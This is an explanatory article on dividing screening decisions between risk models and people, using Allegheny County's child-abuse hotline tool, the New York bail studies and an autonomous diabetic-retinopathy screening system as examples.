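# How much say a risk score should have in a screening decision: machine-only, joint, and human-only with machine input

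## Risk scores, screening decisions and the Allegheny hotline tool

A screening decision is a first yes-or-no choice about whether a case gets closer attention. For example, a radiologist reading a mammogram decides whether to call the patient back for more tests, and a worker at a child-abuse hotline decides whether somebody should investigate the family in a report. Workers "screen in" the cases that should get closer attention and "screen out" the rest. Neither decision settles whether the patient has cancer or whether anyone has hurt the child.

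Some agencies and hospitals give the people who make screening decisions a risk score, a number from a statistical model that ranks cases by the estimated chance of a specified outcome. The agency or hospital must then choose how much the score should count. It can let the score decide cases on its own, divide the cases between the model and its staff, or have a person decide every case using the score as information.

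Much of the evidence on that choice comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has 1.2 million residents and includes Pittsburgh. The county's Department of Human Services (DHS) has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool at its child-abuse hotline since August 2016. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes it as the first automated predictive risk model to aid decisions in child protection. Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan also helped build the tool.

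### How old records become a score

Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) describes how the developers used past reports whose outcomes they could look up. They took 76,964 records from April 2010 to April 2014, each covering one child on one report. For each record, they reconstructed what the county's databases held about the family on the day of the call: earlier hotline reports, jail bookings, juvenile probation, welfare benefits, and treatment for mental illness or addiction. They divided this history into windows of 90, 180, 365 and 548 days and measured amounts as well as presence, so that a long stay in jail could count differently from a short one. This produced more than 800 variables. They then checked what had happened to the child in the two years after each call.

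A regression gives each variable a weight, chosen so that the weighted sum predicts the outcome as closely as possible. The developers kept 112 variables. When a new call comes in, the software pulls the same facts for the family, applies the weights and produces a probability for each child. The tool sorts children into twenty equal bands by this probability, which staff do not see. A score of 20 means a child is in the top 5 percent of estimated risk, and a score of 1 means the bottom 5 percent. The developers left out race but acknowledged that some predictors, such as criminal history, correlate with it.

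The risk score predicts foster care placement better than a simple rule does. A rule that flagged every report in which someone in the family had at least two earlier reports in the past year would have flagged 21 percent of reports. Of the children on those reports, 15 percent entered foster care within two years, compared with 27 percent of the children on the 21 percent of reports with the highest scores.

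The developers' main measure of accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen child who later entered foster care has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who did not. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The developers first reported an AUC of 0.77 to 0.78. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) conceded in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that this was too high, because siblings could be split between the data used to fit the model and the data used to test it. For their second version, they kept all the children on a report in the same set and the AUC was 0.76, which means the model ranks about one in four such pairs in the wrong order.

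### Thresholds and errors

Five terms come up whenever an agency puts a score to use.

- A threshold is the score at which the recommended or automatic action changes. Example: at 17 the screener chooses freely, and at 18 the software recommends an investigation.
- A false positive is a case marked as high-risk in which the outcome does not follow. Example: an investigator visits a high-scoring family and finds the children safe.
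- A false negative is a case marked as low-risk in which the outcome does follow. Example: the hotline closes a low-scoring report, and a parent later injures the child.
- Calibration is the match between predicted and actual frequency. Example: if the model gives 100 children a 20 percent chance of removal from home, courts remove about 20 of them.
- An override is a person's decision against what the score or its default recommends. Example: a supervisor closes a report that the software had marked for investigation.

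The 1-to-20 score is a rank, but it is easy to misread as a probability. In Allegheny County DHS's figures for the first version, the top risk group made up 24 percent of reports, and about 22 percent of the cases in it led to foster care within two years, compared with under 2 percent in the lowest group. Even in the top group, then, more than three-quarters of cases did not end in removal. A threshold that flagged the riskiest quarter caught 58 percent of the children who later entered care. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them, but it would also lead to more investigations of families whose children would never have entered care.

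### Selective labels

Counting errors this way requires knowing the right answer in every case, but the county learns what an investigator would find only for the hotline calls it investigates. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because past decisions determine which cases have a full outcome, or "label", in the data.

If a screener closes a report on a family with a score of 19 and no further record appears, the children may have been safe, or they may have suffered harm that nobody reported. If the screener instead sends an investigator and a judge removes a child, the score looks right, but the removal happened partly because an investigator went to the house. If the investigator arranges help that works and the child stays at home, a good decision appears in the data as a false alarm. Screeners had little chance to learn from these outcomes because, as Rittenhouse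 and colleagues note, nobody told them how their cases turned out.

In Allegheny County, 13 percent of the children whom staff screened in between 2010 and 2014 entered foster care within two years, against 5 percent of those whom staff screened out. Either good judgement by screeners or the investigations themselves would produce that gap. Allegheny County DHS's developers acknowledged that to measure underlying risk they would have needed a group of children whom the agency had left alone after the first call, and that no such group exists. They instead predicted the chance of removal *if* the county investigates. For the second version they therefore used only the 45,801 records, out of 82,211, in which the county had screened the child in. The tool still has to score every new report, including the kinds that screeners used to turn away, about which those records contain the least information.

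Caseworkers and a judge decide whether to remove a child from home, so a model that predicts removal well might be predicting the agency's habits. (The Allegheny County DHS web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* calls the predicted outcome "harm", which is looser than what the model estimates.) Deaths and near-deaths would be a cleaner target, but they are too rare to fit a model on. DHS found 21 children who had been reported more than 50 days before such an event, and screeners had closed the report for 10 of them.

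So the developers turned to hospital records, because a hospital treats a broken arm whether or not the hotline sent anyone to investigate. In the first version's data, 3.14 percent of children who had ever scored 20 had a hospital visit for a physical assault, against 0.18 percent of those whose highest score was 1. For accidental falls the rates were much closer, at 5.25 and 3.79 percent. This is fair evidence that the score tracks more than agency habit, but some of those visits came before the report and may have prompted it. When Vaithianathan and colleagues counted only visits after the report, the association was weaker, with the odds of treatment for an abusive injury 1.46 times as high after a high-risk report as after any other. They used cancer as a check, since a maltreatment score should not predict it. The score did not reliably predict cancer across all children, but it did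 among non-Black children, with odds 1.68 times as high, which suggests that it also picks up something about general ill health or hospital use.

### One call, in order

A teacher might call to say that two brothers keep coming to school hungry and in dirty clothes. State law puts such reports into two categories. Allegations of abuse or severe neglect fall under "child protective services", and the county must investigate them whatever the risk score. These made up 17 percent of reports in 2015. The teacher's report alleges ordinary neglect, so it falls under "general protective services", where the county can decide whether to investigate. The tool can influence only these decisions. Before the county adopted it, staff screened in a little under half of general protective services reports.

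The screener questions the teacher, identifies everyone in the household and looks up the family's past contact with county services. Screeners could do all of this before 2016. But a report can involve many people with long files, and the office makes more than 80 screening decisions a day. Nothing ensured that two screeners would give the same jail record the same weight, or that they would look at it at all.

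Next the screener rates the risk and the threat to the child's safety, and records both ratings before running the tool. This puts a human judgement on file before the score appears. The software scores each child separately and displays only the highest score. Vaithianathan and colleagues give an example with two children from the first version, which ran one model for removal and one for a repeat report. The older child scores 12 for removal and 15 for a repeat report, the younger scores 7 and 11, and the screener sees 15. With the removal model alone, the screener would see 12.

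Showing the highest score among a family's children prevents an average from hiding one child's high risk. It also makes high scores more common, because a family with four children has four chances of getting one. The scale is built so that 15 percent of children score from 18 to 20, but 24 percent of reports met the second version's high-risk test. Some reports have no score because the tool lacks enough information about the people involved. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that 92.5 percent of reports had a score in the period studied.

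The screener then makes a recommendation, and the supervisor reviews it. If they want more information, they can order a field screen, which is a visit to check on the children before deciding. County rules call for one in some situations, such as when the allegations affect a child of three or younger. If they screen the report in, an investigator from a regional office takes over and has 60 days to finish. The investigator never sees the score, so it can't directly influence a later decision to remove a child. This matters for the families and for anyone who wants to use removals to check the model.

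### The defaults at either end of the scale

Most scores come with no instruction, but the highest ones do. In the first version, a removal score of 18 or more displayed the words "mandatory screen-in". The label overstated the requirement, because a supervisor could still approve closing the report, and the county recorded and reviewed each override. DHS had chosen the threshold to catch as many as possible of the children who had died or nearly died from maltreatment, and it caught 49 percent of 123 such cases. That figure does not predict how many deaths the tool would avert, because the incident came more than 50 days after the report in only 18 cases.

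With the second version of the tool, the county introduced a "high-risk protocol" for reports where the top score was above 17 and at least one child was 16 or younger. The screen showed the protocol's name instead of the score, the software defaulted the report to an investigation, and a supervisor who disagreed had to explain why in writing. A later "low-risk protocol" recommended screening out reports where the top score was below 11 and every child was at least 12. It covered only 4 percent of reports at first, leaving 72 percent with no default. Staff can override the low-risk recommendation without a supervisor's approval, which they cannot do with the high-risk default.

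The county has since changed the criteria. According to an April 2024 paper from Allegheny County DHS, a household meets the high-risk test if it has a score of 18 to 20 and a child under 16, and the low-risk test if it has a score of 1 to 12 and all the children are seven or older. The new age limit in the low-risk test brings in many families that the original limit excluded. Supervisors regularly override both defaults, and researchers disagree about how staff use the score.

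### Versions, and where the tool stands in 2026

| Version | In use | Outcome predicted | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2016 to November 2018 | Removal within two years if screened in; repeat report within two years if screened out | None (original model) |
| 2 | From late 2018 | Removal only | New statistical method; adds birth records and the allegations; drops welfare benefits and most behavioral health data |
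| 3 | From July 2019 | Removal only | Updated model |

Dropping the repeat-report model was the most consequential of these changes. A high score on it could reflect a custody dispute in which one parent kept calling the hotline. Referral is also the most racially disproportionate step in the process, so a model of future referrals over-represented Black children. Screeners had found its high scores less convincing, and it added nothing to the removal model when the developers compared both with hospital injuries. The welfare data were dropped because the county's records had changed and no longer matched those used to set the original weights.

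The new method was LASSO, a form of regression that shrinks weak weights to zero. DHS dates version 2 to December 2018 and Rittenhouse and colleagues date the switch to November, while a Stanford University evaluation for Allegheny County DHS (2024) counts full implementation of the LASSO tool only from 27 October 2019. Two before-and-after studies may therefore measure different tools under the same name.

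According to Allegheny County DHS, the tool was still in use in October 2026. Version 3 was the most recent model when Rittenhouse and colleagues published that year. The county has also advised other places considering similar tools, and by 2024 Los Angeles County and several Colorado counties were using their own decision aids.

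## A framework of three arrangements and how to choose among them

Allegheny County's tool combines scores with defaults that staff can override. Samuel Oh's undergraduate thesis, *An Ethical and Technical Evaluation of the Use of Machine Learning Models* (Oh, 2020), offers names for this and other ways of dividing a decision between people and a model, along with some tests for choosing among them. Oh submitted the thesis in December 2019 for a joint degree in computer science and philosophy at Harvard College. Oh reasons from examples and ran no experiment. Oh thinks researchers usually skip the question of how much of the decision a model should make, and that designers should settle it before they build anything.

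### The three arrangements

In a machine-only decision, the model's output settles every case, though people may check the results from time to time. In a joint decision, the model settles some cases and passes the rest to a person, for instance when its confidence is below 90 percent. In a human decision with machine input, a person decides every case and the model only supplies information.

Oh distinguishes two forms of machine input. A fail-safe prompts the person to look again only when the model's prediction conflicts with the person's decision, as in a tool that researchers designed for doctors who implant heart pumps. If a hotline screener decided to close a report, the software would interrupt only if the family's score was high. An information aid helps the person reason about the case without recommending an outcome. It might show the screener that the father left jail last month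 and that three earlier callers described the same problem, and leave the screener to judge what that means.

### Four tests

Oh's table matches each arrangement to the kind of task it suits.

| Test | Machine-only | Joint | Human with fail-safe | Human with information aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far the task generalises across contexts | High | Medium to low | Low | Low |
| How grave a mistake is | Low | Medium to high | High | High |
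| Aim | Save resources; improve accuracy and consistency | Save resources; improve accuracy and consistency | Improve accuracy and consistency | Improve accuracy and consistency |
| What the tool helps with | What to decide | What to decide | What to decide | How to decide |

A task generalises well when every case can be decided on the same few considerations. The last row describes the tool rather than the task, so it is more useful for checking a design than for choosing an arrangement.

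Spam filtering suits a machine-only decision. Oh cites an estimate of 14.5 billion spam messages a day, about 45 percent of all email, which is too many to sort by hand. The only consideration is how likely a message is to be spam. The user can correct most mistakes with a click. Losing an important message is worse, but the email provider can make this rarer by setting the threshold to let more spam through.

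A doctor deciding whether to test a patient for melanoma, a skin cancer, has more to weigh. The patient may not be able to afford the test, and the clinic's decisions may put some groups at a disadvantage. A needless test costs money and causes worry, while a missed melanoma can spread. Still, doctors can measure the outcome directly and verify it easily. Oh recommends a joint decision here, mainly for accuracy and consistency, but also for some savings.

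At the hotline, screeners weigh parents' privacy, fairness between families and the limited number of investigators against the chance that an investigation will find something. False positives and false negatives are both serious. For these reasons, Oh rejects a machine-only decision.

The hotline fits the table's entries for a joint decision and for a human one about equally well, so the tests do not settle the choice between them. Oh agrees that either would suit the context. The only reason to reject the joint decision is that the county insists that staff keep full control. The recommendation for the hotline therefore depends partly on a policy that the framework was supposed to help the county choose.

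The test of aims is also less clear than the table suggests. One aim in Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) is to avoid intrusive investigations where maltreatment is unlikely, and each investigation avoided also frees an investigator. The same paper cites a Colorado study in which Fitzpatrick and colleagues estimated that a screening model cut processing time by about 5 percent per report, even though staff still made the decisions.

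### A second decision-maker described as an aid

The tool makers' methodology report, published by Allegheny County DHS, distinguishes only two uses of a predictive score. A score can replace a worker's decision, as when software automatically screens in children because of their scores, or it can "augment and standardize" workers' decisions. The report says that the county wanted the second use and that nobody had ever intended the algorithm to replace human decision-making.

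Oh objects that this leaves no place for a person and a model to share the cases. It also gives screeners no instruction for when their judgement conflicts with the score, and Oh blames this gap for uneven use among staff. The score adds nothing if screeners always keep to their own view, and it replaces them if they always follow it. To standardise decisions, the score has to change some screeners' minds, and its makers did not explain when it should.

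The two-way split fits the makers' own tool badly. Their example of replacement is an automatic screen-in, which differs from the "mandatory screen-in" of the first version only because a supervisor could override the mandatory one. The tables in their report label the mandatory group "Auto".

Oh concludes that the designers built something like a second decision-maker, although the county describes it as an aid. The screener rates the family's risk, and then the software produces its own rating as a single number without reasons. When the two ratings conflict, the screener has competing advice but no help with how to decide. Oh is less clear about which arrangement the design does suit. One sentence of the thesis names the fail-safe, and the next names a machine-only or joint decision.

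Oh argues that the existing tool could work as a fail-safe if the county told staff to use it that way. Screeners would carry on if the score agreed with their own rating, and if it conflicted, they would go through the file again for something they had missed. But Oh warns that screeners might shift their own ratings over time towards the score they expect, and that they cannot tell from a number without an explanation where in the file to look.

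Oh therefore proposes turning the tool into an information aid. Designers could make the score easier to interpret, or drop it and highlight the features of a case that matter most to a screening decision. Oh leaves the layout of the display to later research on how screeners work.

The score is hard to explain. Its makers warn that even researchers cannot interpret the model's variables and weights, because the method can discard a strong predictor when another variable provides much the same information. A list of the top five reasons for a score could therefore omit the fact that matters most to a screener. Dropping the score avoids that problem, but then somebody has to choose which facts to highlight, and the screener loses the prediction. The county has moved in the opposite direction from Oh's proposal by hiding the number under its high-risk protocol, so staff learn the least from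 the tool when it most strongly recommends an investigation.

### Whether grave mistakes call for a human

Oh would leave grave decisions to people because institutions already have ways to assign responsibility and liability when a person makes a mistake. That is a good reason to keep somebody answerable, but it doesn't show that the person will make fewer mistakes, which matters at least as much to the families and patients concerned.

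*When Machines Will Take Over?* (Ahsen, Ayvaci and Mookerjee, 2023) treats the gravity of a mistake as a cost and uses a mathematical model to work out who should decide. In the model, a hospital can have a radiologist read all its mammograms, have an algorithm read them all, or have the algorithm clear the low-risk images and leave the rest to the radiologist. The hospital chooses the arrangement with the lowest total cost of readings, follow-up tests and lawsuits over missed cancers. If the radiologist is accurate enough to be worth the expense, the best choice depends on the algorithm's quality. The radiologist should read everything if the algorithm is weak, the two should split the work if it is better, and the algorithm should read everything if it is very good.

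Giving more weight to missed cancers lowers the threshold in this model. The radiologist then reads more images if the work is split, and the hospital recalls more patients if it is automated. The added weight does not by itself favour the radiologist, because radiologists miss cancers too. Ahsen and colleagues cite a screening programme in which radiologists missed 27 percent of cancers. If an algorithm missed 20 percent with no more false alarms, giving missed cancers more weight would strengthen the case for the algorithm.

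The hospital in this model considers only its own costs and ignores a patient's anxiety after a false alarm. The calculation also requires error rates for both the radiologist and the algorithm. A county can't reliably calculate the equivalent rates for its hotline because of selective labels.

Comparing error rates also assumes that the person and the model have the same objective. Rastogi, Liu and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2023), point out that their objectives often differ. They cite a hospital tool that predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for the need for care and contributed to worse decisions for Black patients than for white ones. The Allegheny model predicts removal from home, while a screener may be judging whether the child is safe tonight. A model can be better than the screener at predicting removal and still be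 worse at judging whether the child is safe.

Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, give a better argument than Oh's for human involvement. They would keep people in high-risk tasks even where AI is more accurate on average, because people may prevent rare errors with very serious consequences. This works only if people catch those errors without adding as many of their own. The paper also reports a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which combining people and AI tended to beat either alone when people alone were more accurate than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

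Relative accuracy therefore belongs among the tests, but Oh's table omits it. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, includes a test close to it, based on the AI's record on the specific type of task. A system with no record starts with little or no autonomy and can gain more only through evidence from work at lower levels of autonomy. The framework also includes how easily somebody can verify the output, which Oh mentions in the melanoma example but leaves out of the table. *HAIF* restricts the use of AI, whatever its record, where errors are serious and verification is hard, as is probably the case for the hotline.

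### When advice makes the decision worse

A person and a model can each be accurate and still do badly together. In the mathematical framework of Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026, *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*), the model's advice adds information that the person lacks, but the person may misuse the advice. The advice makes decisions worse when the harm from misuse exceeds the value of the new information.

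The misuse they study is double counting. A screener might read that a mother has been in jail, grow worried, and then see a high score. If the score is high largely because of that jail record, it adds little new information, but the screener may treat it as independent confirmation and become too confident.

What an agency should do then depends on how much the person's information and the model's overlap:

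- With little overlap, the person does best with the advice, until the model becomes good enough to decide alone.
- With moderate overlap, a weak model makes the person worse, so the agency should withhold its advice. A better model helps, and a very good one should decide alone.
- With heavy overlap, advising the person is never the best choice. The agency should switch directly from a person without advice to a machine-only decision once the model is good enough.

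These results assume that people never learn to correct for the overlap. At the Allegheny hotline, the overlap has probably grown. In training for the first version, the makers told staff that the score did not reflect the current allegations, so only the screener had that information. The second version added the allegations to the model.

This analysis also adds an option missing from Oh's table, a person who decides without a score. Afroogh and colleagues reject that option, arguing that leaving AI out always wastes a useful resource. But they also cite Dai and Singh, who found that hospitals sometimes do best without AI for patients at intermediate risk. An agency choosing an arrangement should compare each one with having no score.

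### Authority on paper and influence in practice

Oh sorts arrangements by who has the right to decide. In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole called this right formal authority and contrasted it with real authority, effective control over what happens. A supervisor who signs whatever the software recommends has formal authority but little real authority.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) uses Aghion and Tirole's model to study how formal authority affects effort. In the model, an employer gives the final choice to either a worker or an AI. The AI finds the employer's best option with probability E. The worker can also search, but searching takes effort, and the worker may prefer a different option from the employer.

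When the worker has the final choice, a successful search lets them pick that favourite, which is worth b to them. If their search fails, they accept whatever the AI has found. If the AI finds something with probability E, and its choice is worth a fraction β of the favourite, the worker's expected gain from a successful search is (1 − βE)b. When the AI has the final choice, the worker's search matters only if the AI finds nothing, so the gain is (1 − E)b, which is never larger because β is at most 1. The worker therefore searches less when the AI has the final choice, and may, in the paper's words, "fall asleep at the wheel".

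As an illustration, let E be 0.6, β be 0.5 and b be 1, and let a search that succeeds with probability e reduce the worker's payoff by e²/2. The worker's search then succeeds 70 percent of the time with the worker in charge and 40 percent with the AI in charge. If the worker's favourite option gives the employer 90 percent of the best possible result, the employer averages 81 percent of that result with the worker in charge and 74 percent with the AI in charge. If the favourite gives the employer only 60 percent, the averages fall to 60 and 70 percent, so the AI should decide.

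This gives a reason for human authority that does not depend on gravity or liability. Athey told Miller (2020) that an employer might leave people in charge even when an AI can decide better, because having the decision motivates them to pay attention. The model also implies that an employer can gain from a worse AI, because a system that is less reliable, or that favours options the worker dislikes, can keep the worker searching. A county could hardly justify using worse scores about children for this purpose. The model is purely theoretical, and it assumes that workers make an effort only when they get something out of it, which may not describe hotline staff well.

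Staff at the Allegheny hotline have kept formal authority over neglect reports, but their real authority is harder to measure. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff agreed with 61 percent of the automatic screen-in flags between December 2016 and November 2018, so they clearly felt able to refuse. This figure does not measure how often the flag changed a decision, because staff would have investigated many of those families anyway. In the tool makers' historical data, staff had screened in 75 percent of the reports in that risk group before any score existed. The two percentages cover different mixes of reports, so they do not show that the flag made staff less likely to investigate. To measure the score's influence, a researcher needs to know what the same staff would have done without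 it.

Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, gets closer to this by analysing verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored mid-range scores and paid attention to very high and very low ones. When a score conflicted with their decision, they tended to explain the conflict away, for instance by pointing out that the algorithm relied too heavily on the past, and were unlikely to change the decision. They seem to have had real as well as formal authority.

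### One tool, several arrangements

No single row or column of Oh's table describes the Allegheny hotline. When the law requires the county to investigate an allegation, the score is irrelevant. For a neglect report with a middling score, the screener decides with the score as input. The score is neither a fail-safe, because it appears whether or not the screener disagrees with it, nor an information aid, because it doesn't help the screener reason. For reports under the high-risk or low-risk protocol, the software selects an action unless staff override it.

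Oh analyses the tool as a single score and does not discuss how a default affects the division of authority. If a busy supervisor lets a default stand without reading the file, nobody has decided that case individually, so the decision is machine-only in practice, even though a person formally makes every decision.

Engineers have older and more detailed scales for describing such mixtures. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels of automation, from a person who works without help to a computer that acts and ignores the person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens later divided the work into four functions, each of which can be automated to a different level. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) summarises these functions as acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out.

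On this scheme, the Allegheny tool automates a great deal of the first two functions, because it gathers and weighs the family's records without the screener's help. It automates the choice of action only slightly for a middling score, and much more for a report with a default. Investigators carry out the visit themselves. The tool can therefore be highly automated while people keep most of the control over the decision. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued that this combination is possible in general.

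*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found support for a similar distinction in people's preferences about AI in everyday life and work. Participants often described letting an AI do large parts of a task while a person kept authority over the important decisions. The paper separates how much of the task the AI performs, how involved the person remains, and how far the AI directs the activity.

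An agency can use these distinctions to choose an arrangement for each step and each range of scores. For example, it could let software close the lowest-scoring reports, give screeners an information aid for those in the middle, and add a fail-safe for when screeners are about to close a high-scoring report. Each choice would need its own evidence, because a model that is safe to use for closing low-risk reports may still be a poor guide to the rest.

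## The case for letting the machine decide

The argument for machine-only decisions began in psychology, long before hotlines had software that could make them. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared the clinical method of predicting what a person will do, in which an expert studies the file and judges, with the statistical or actuarial method, in which a fixed formula combines the facts. He found about twenty studies that had tried both, on questions such as whether a parolee would reoffend or a student would get good grades. The formula matched or beat the expert in nearly all of them.

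*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) pooled 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than experts on average. Formulas were substantially better in a third to almost half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts were substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. The rest were close to ties. Supporters of machine-only decisions count a tie as a win for the formula, because it costs very little to run once it is built, while an agency has to pay an expert for every case.

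Machines don't always predict better than people. *Psychological AI* (2023) points to COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that US courts have consulted for more than a million defendants. It uses over 130 variables and predicts no more accurately than online workers with little or no experience of the task. But those workers learned after each answer whether they had been right. In *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020), Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues withheld that feedback, which hotline screeners don't get either, and the algorithm did better than the people.

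### Treating like cases alike

A formula reaches the same decision for two families with identical records, while experts differ, sometimes widely. In *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024) studied free pre-pregnancy check-ups in China, where doctors judged whether a couple faced a high risk of an abnormal birth. Among doctors with at least 300 diagnoses, the average false-alarm rate was 24 percent, with a standard deviation of 23 points. Some doctors called almost every couple high-risk and others almost none.

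The algorithm in this study had a modest AUC, just above 0.68, but it outperformed 46 percent of the doctors. In a separate set of records, the researchers replaced those doctors' diagnoses with the algorithm's and kept the other doctors' diagnoses. The share of abnormal births detected rose by 46.6 percent, and the false-alarm rate fell by 10.1 percent.

Feng and colleagues warn that such gains don't always prove that an algorithm has more predictive skill than doctors. Equally skilled doctors may differ in how much they fear missing a case. In an invented example, two doctors each catch a share of abnormal births equal to the square root of their false-alarm rate. One flags few couples, with a false-alarm rate of 4 percent, and catches 20 percent of abnormal births. The other flags many, with a false-alarm rate of 64 percent, and catches 80 percent. With equal caseloads, they average 50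 percent caught and 34 percent false alarms. An algorithm with exactly their skill, using one threshold for everybody, would catch 58 percent at the same 34 percent false-alarm rate.

The algorithm in the example has no information that the doctors lack, so its only advantage is consistency. A hospital could get the same gain if it could persuade its doctors to share a threshold.

### The New York bail simulation

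The best-known modern version of the argument concerns judges. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In New York, judges were supposed to base that decision on whether the defendant would come back to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on the current charge, criminal record and age of defendants whom judges had released, and tested it on other defendants.

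They then simulated a court in which the model ranked defendants by risk and jailed the riskiest. If it jailed as many people as the judges had, failures to appear would fall by up to 24.7 percent. If it kept failures to appear at the same level, the number of people in jail would fall by up to 41.9 percent. Judges had released almost half of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1 percent.

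These figures are subject to the selective labels problem, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. For their headline figures, Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded characteristics. This assumption overstates the model's performance if judges jailed people because of warning signs missing from the records.

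Their second method avoids that assumption by using differences between judges. The way courts assigned cases gave strict and lenient judges similar defendants. The researchers took the people whom the most lenient judges had released and had the model pick some of them to jail, riskiest first, until the overall jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. All these people had been released, so their outcomes were known. The model's choices would have prevented more failures to appear than the stricter judges' choices did. This is good evidence that the model ranked defendants better, but the method can't show what would happen if a court released people whom even lenient judges jail.

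Kleinberg and colleagues also built a model to predict the judges' own decisions. Following that model would have produced better results than the judges' actual decisions, which suggests that judges mostly made things worse when they departed from their usual pattern. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the Bureau of Justice Assistance's digest of the study for the justice system, mentions a defendant's demeanour as one factor that can sway a judge but is not in the model.

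The study was a simulation, and no judge actually handed a decision to the machine. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes newer work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that offers more rigorous ways to estimate a system's performance under selective labels, again with an example from criminal justice.

### Setting the threshold from costs

Kleinberg and colleagues did not have to say how bad each kind of mistake is, because they held either the jailing rate or the failure rate fixed. An agency that wants a machine to decide cases does have to. Let p be the estimated risk that a report is a true case, and let c_FN and c_FP measure how bad it is to miss a true case and to investigate needlessly. Correct decisions count as zero on the same scale.

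Closing a report is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × c_FN. Investigating is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. The agency should investigate when

p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP

Adding p × c_FP to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the threshold:

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Suppose a county decides that missing a true case is nine times as bad as a needless investigation. With c_FP at 1 and c_FN at 9, the threshold is 10 percent.

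| Estimated risk | Expected cost of closing | Expected cost of investigating | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.36 | 0.96 | Close |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 | Either |
| 25% | 2.25 | 0.75 | Investigate |

The risk threshold for investigating depends only on how bad a missed case is relative to a needless investigation, so that ratio can be calculated from the threshold an agency uses. An agency that starts investigating at a risk of 25 percent is acting as if a missed case were three times as bad as a needless investigation, even if nobody there has said so.

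The rule requires a calibrated probability, so a county can't apply it directly to a rank from 1 to 20. It also assumes that an investigation prevents all the harm. If investigations prevent only half, the benefit of investigating a true case falls from 9 to 4.5 and the threshold rises to 1/5.5, or about 18 percent. If more reports pass the threshold than investigators can handle, the agency has to work down from the highest risk and stop when it runs out of staff.

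Once an agency has decided how much weight to give each kind of error and trusts the model's probabilities, it can decide every case by arithmetic. A person who overrides the result must either have information that the model lacks or disagree with the agency about the weights. Supporters of machine-only decisions doubt that screeners often have such information, and they don't think a screener should settle a disagreement about the weights alone.

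### A machine that screens for eye disease

Health care generally does not use machine-only decisions, which Oh thought understandable because its decisions are grave and depend on context. But in April 2018, more than a year before Oh submitted the thesis, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that does make a machine-only decision. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Doctors can treat it best when they find it early, but fewer than half of patients with diabetes have eye exams as often as recommended.

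A member of staff at an ordinary clinic takes four photographs of the patient's retinas. One algorithm checks whether the images are good enough and prompts staff to retake them if they aren't. A second looks for signs such as small haemorrhages and uses them to determine whether the patient has more than mild disease. If so, the patient is referred to an eye specialist; otherwise, the patient is screened again in a year. No doctor reads the images before the patient gets the result. The system decides who needs a closer look, and the specialist makes the full diagnosis and handles any treatment.

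*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the system on patients at ten primary care sites who had no earlier diagnosis of the disease. Michael Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system. Existing clinic staff, given four hours of training, took the pictures for the system. Expert photographers also took wider, three-dimensional images and scans, which a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded. The trial therefore compared the system's results with those of a much better examination than the one the system used.

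The researchers could fully analyse results for 819 of the 900 people who enrolled. The system caught 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease, missing 25, and cleared 556 of the 621 without it, giving 65 false alarms. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity (the share of patients with more than mild disease that it caught) was 87.2 percent and specificity (the share of the other patients that it cleared) was 90.7 percent. Both exceeded the targets agreed in advance, which were 85 and 82.5 percent.

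The system missed mostly milder cases, and it flagged all 16 patients with the most advanced form. It could not get a usable image for 33 other patients, 10 of whom had the disease. Such a decision is also narrow. The system did not flag six of the 11 patients with an enlarged optic cup (the hollow in the centre of the optic disc), a possible sign of glaucoma, because it does not look for glaucoma.

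The machine's 87 percent detection rate is higher than the rates for ophthalmologists in earlier studies cited by Abràmoff and colleagues: ophthalmologists examining eyes directly caught 33, 34 and 73 percent by the same standard. Autonomous testing can also get more patients examined. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026) reports that in the ACCESS randomised trial of young people with diabetes, everyone offered the autonomous test at a diabetes visit completed an eye exam, compared with 22 percent of those who got a conventional referral. Among patients with abnormal results, 64 percent went on to see an eye-care provider, compared with 22 percent in the control group.

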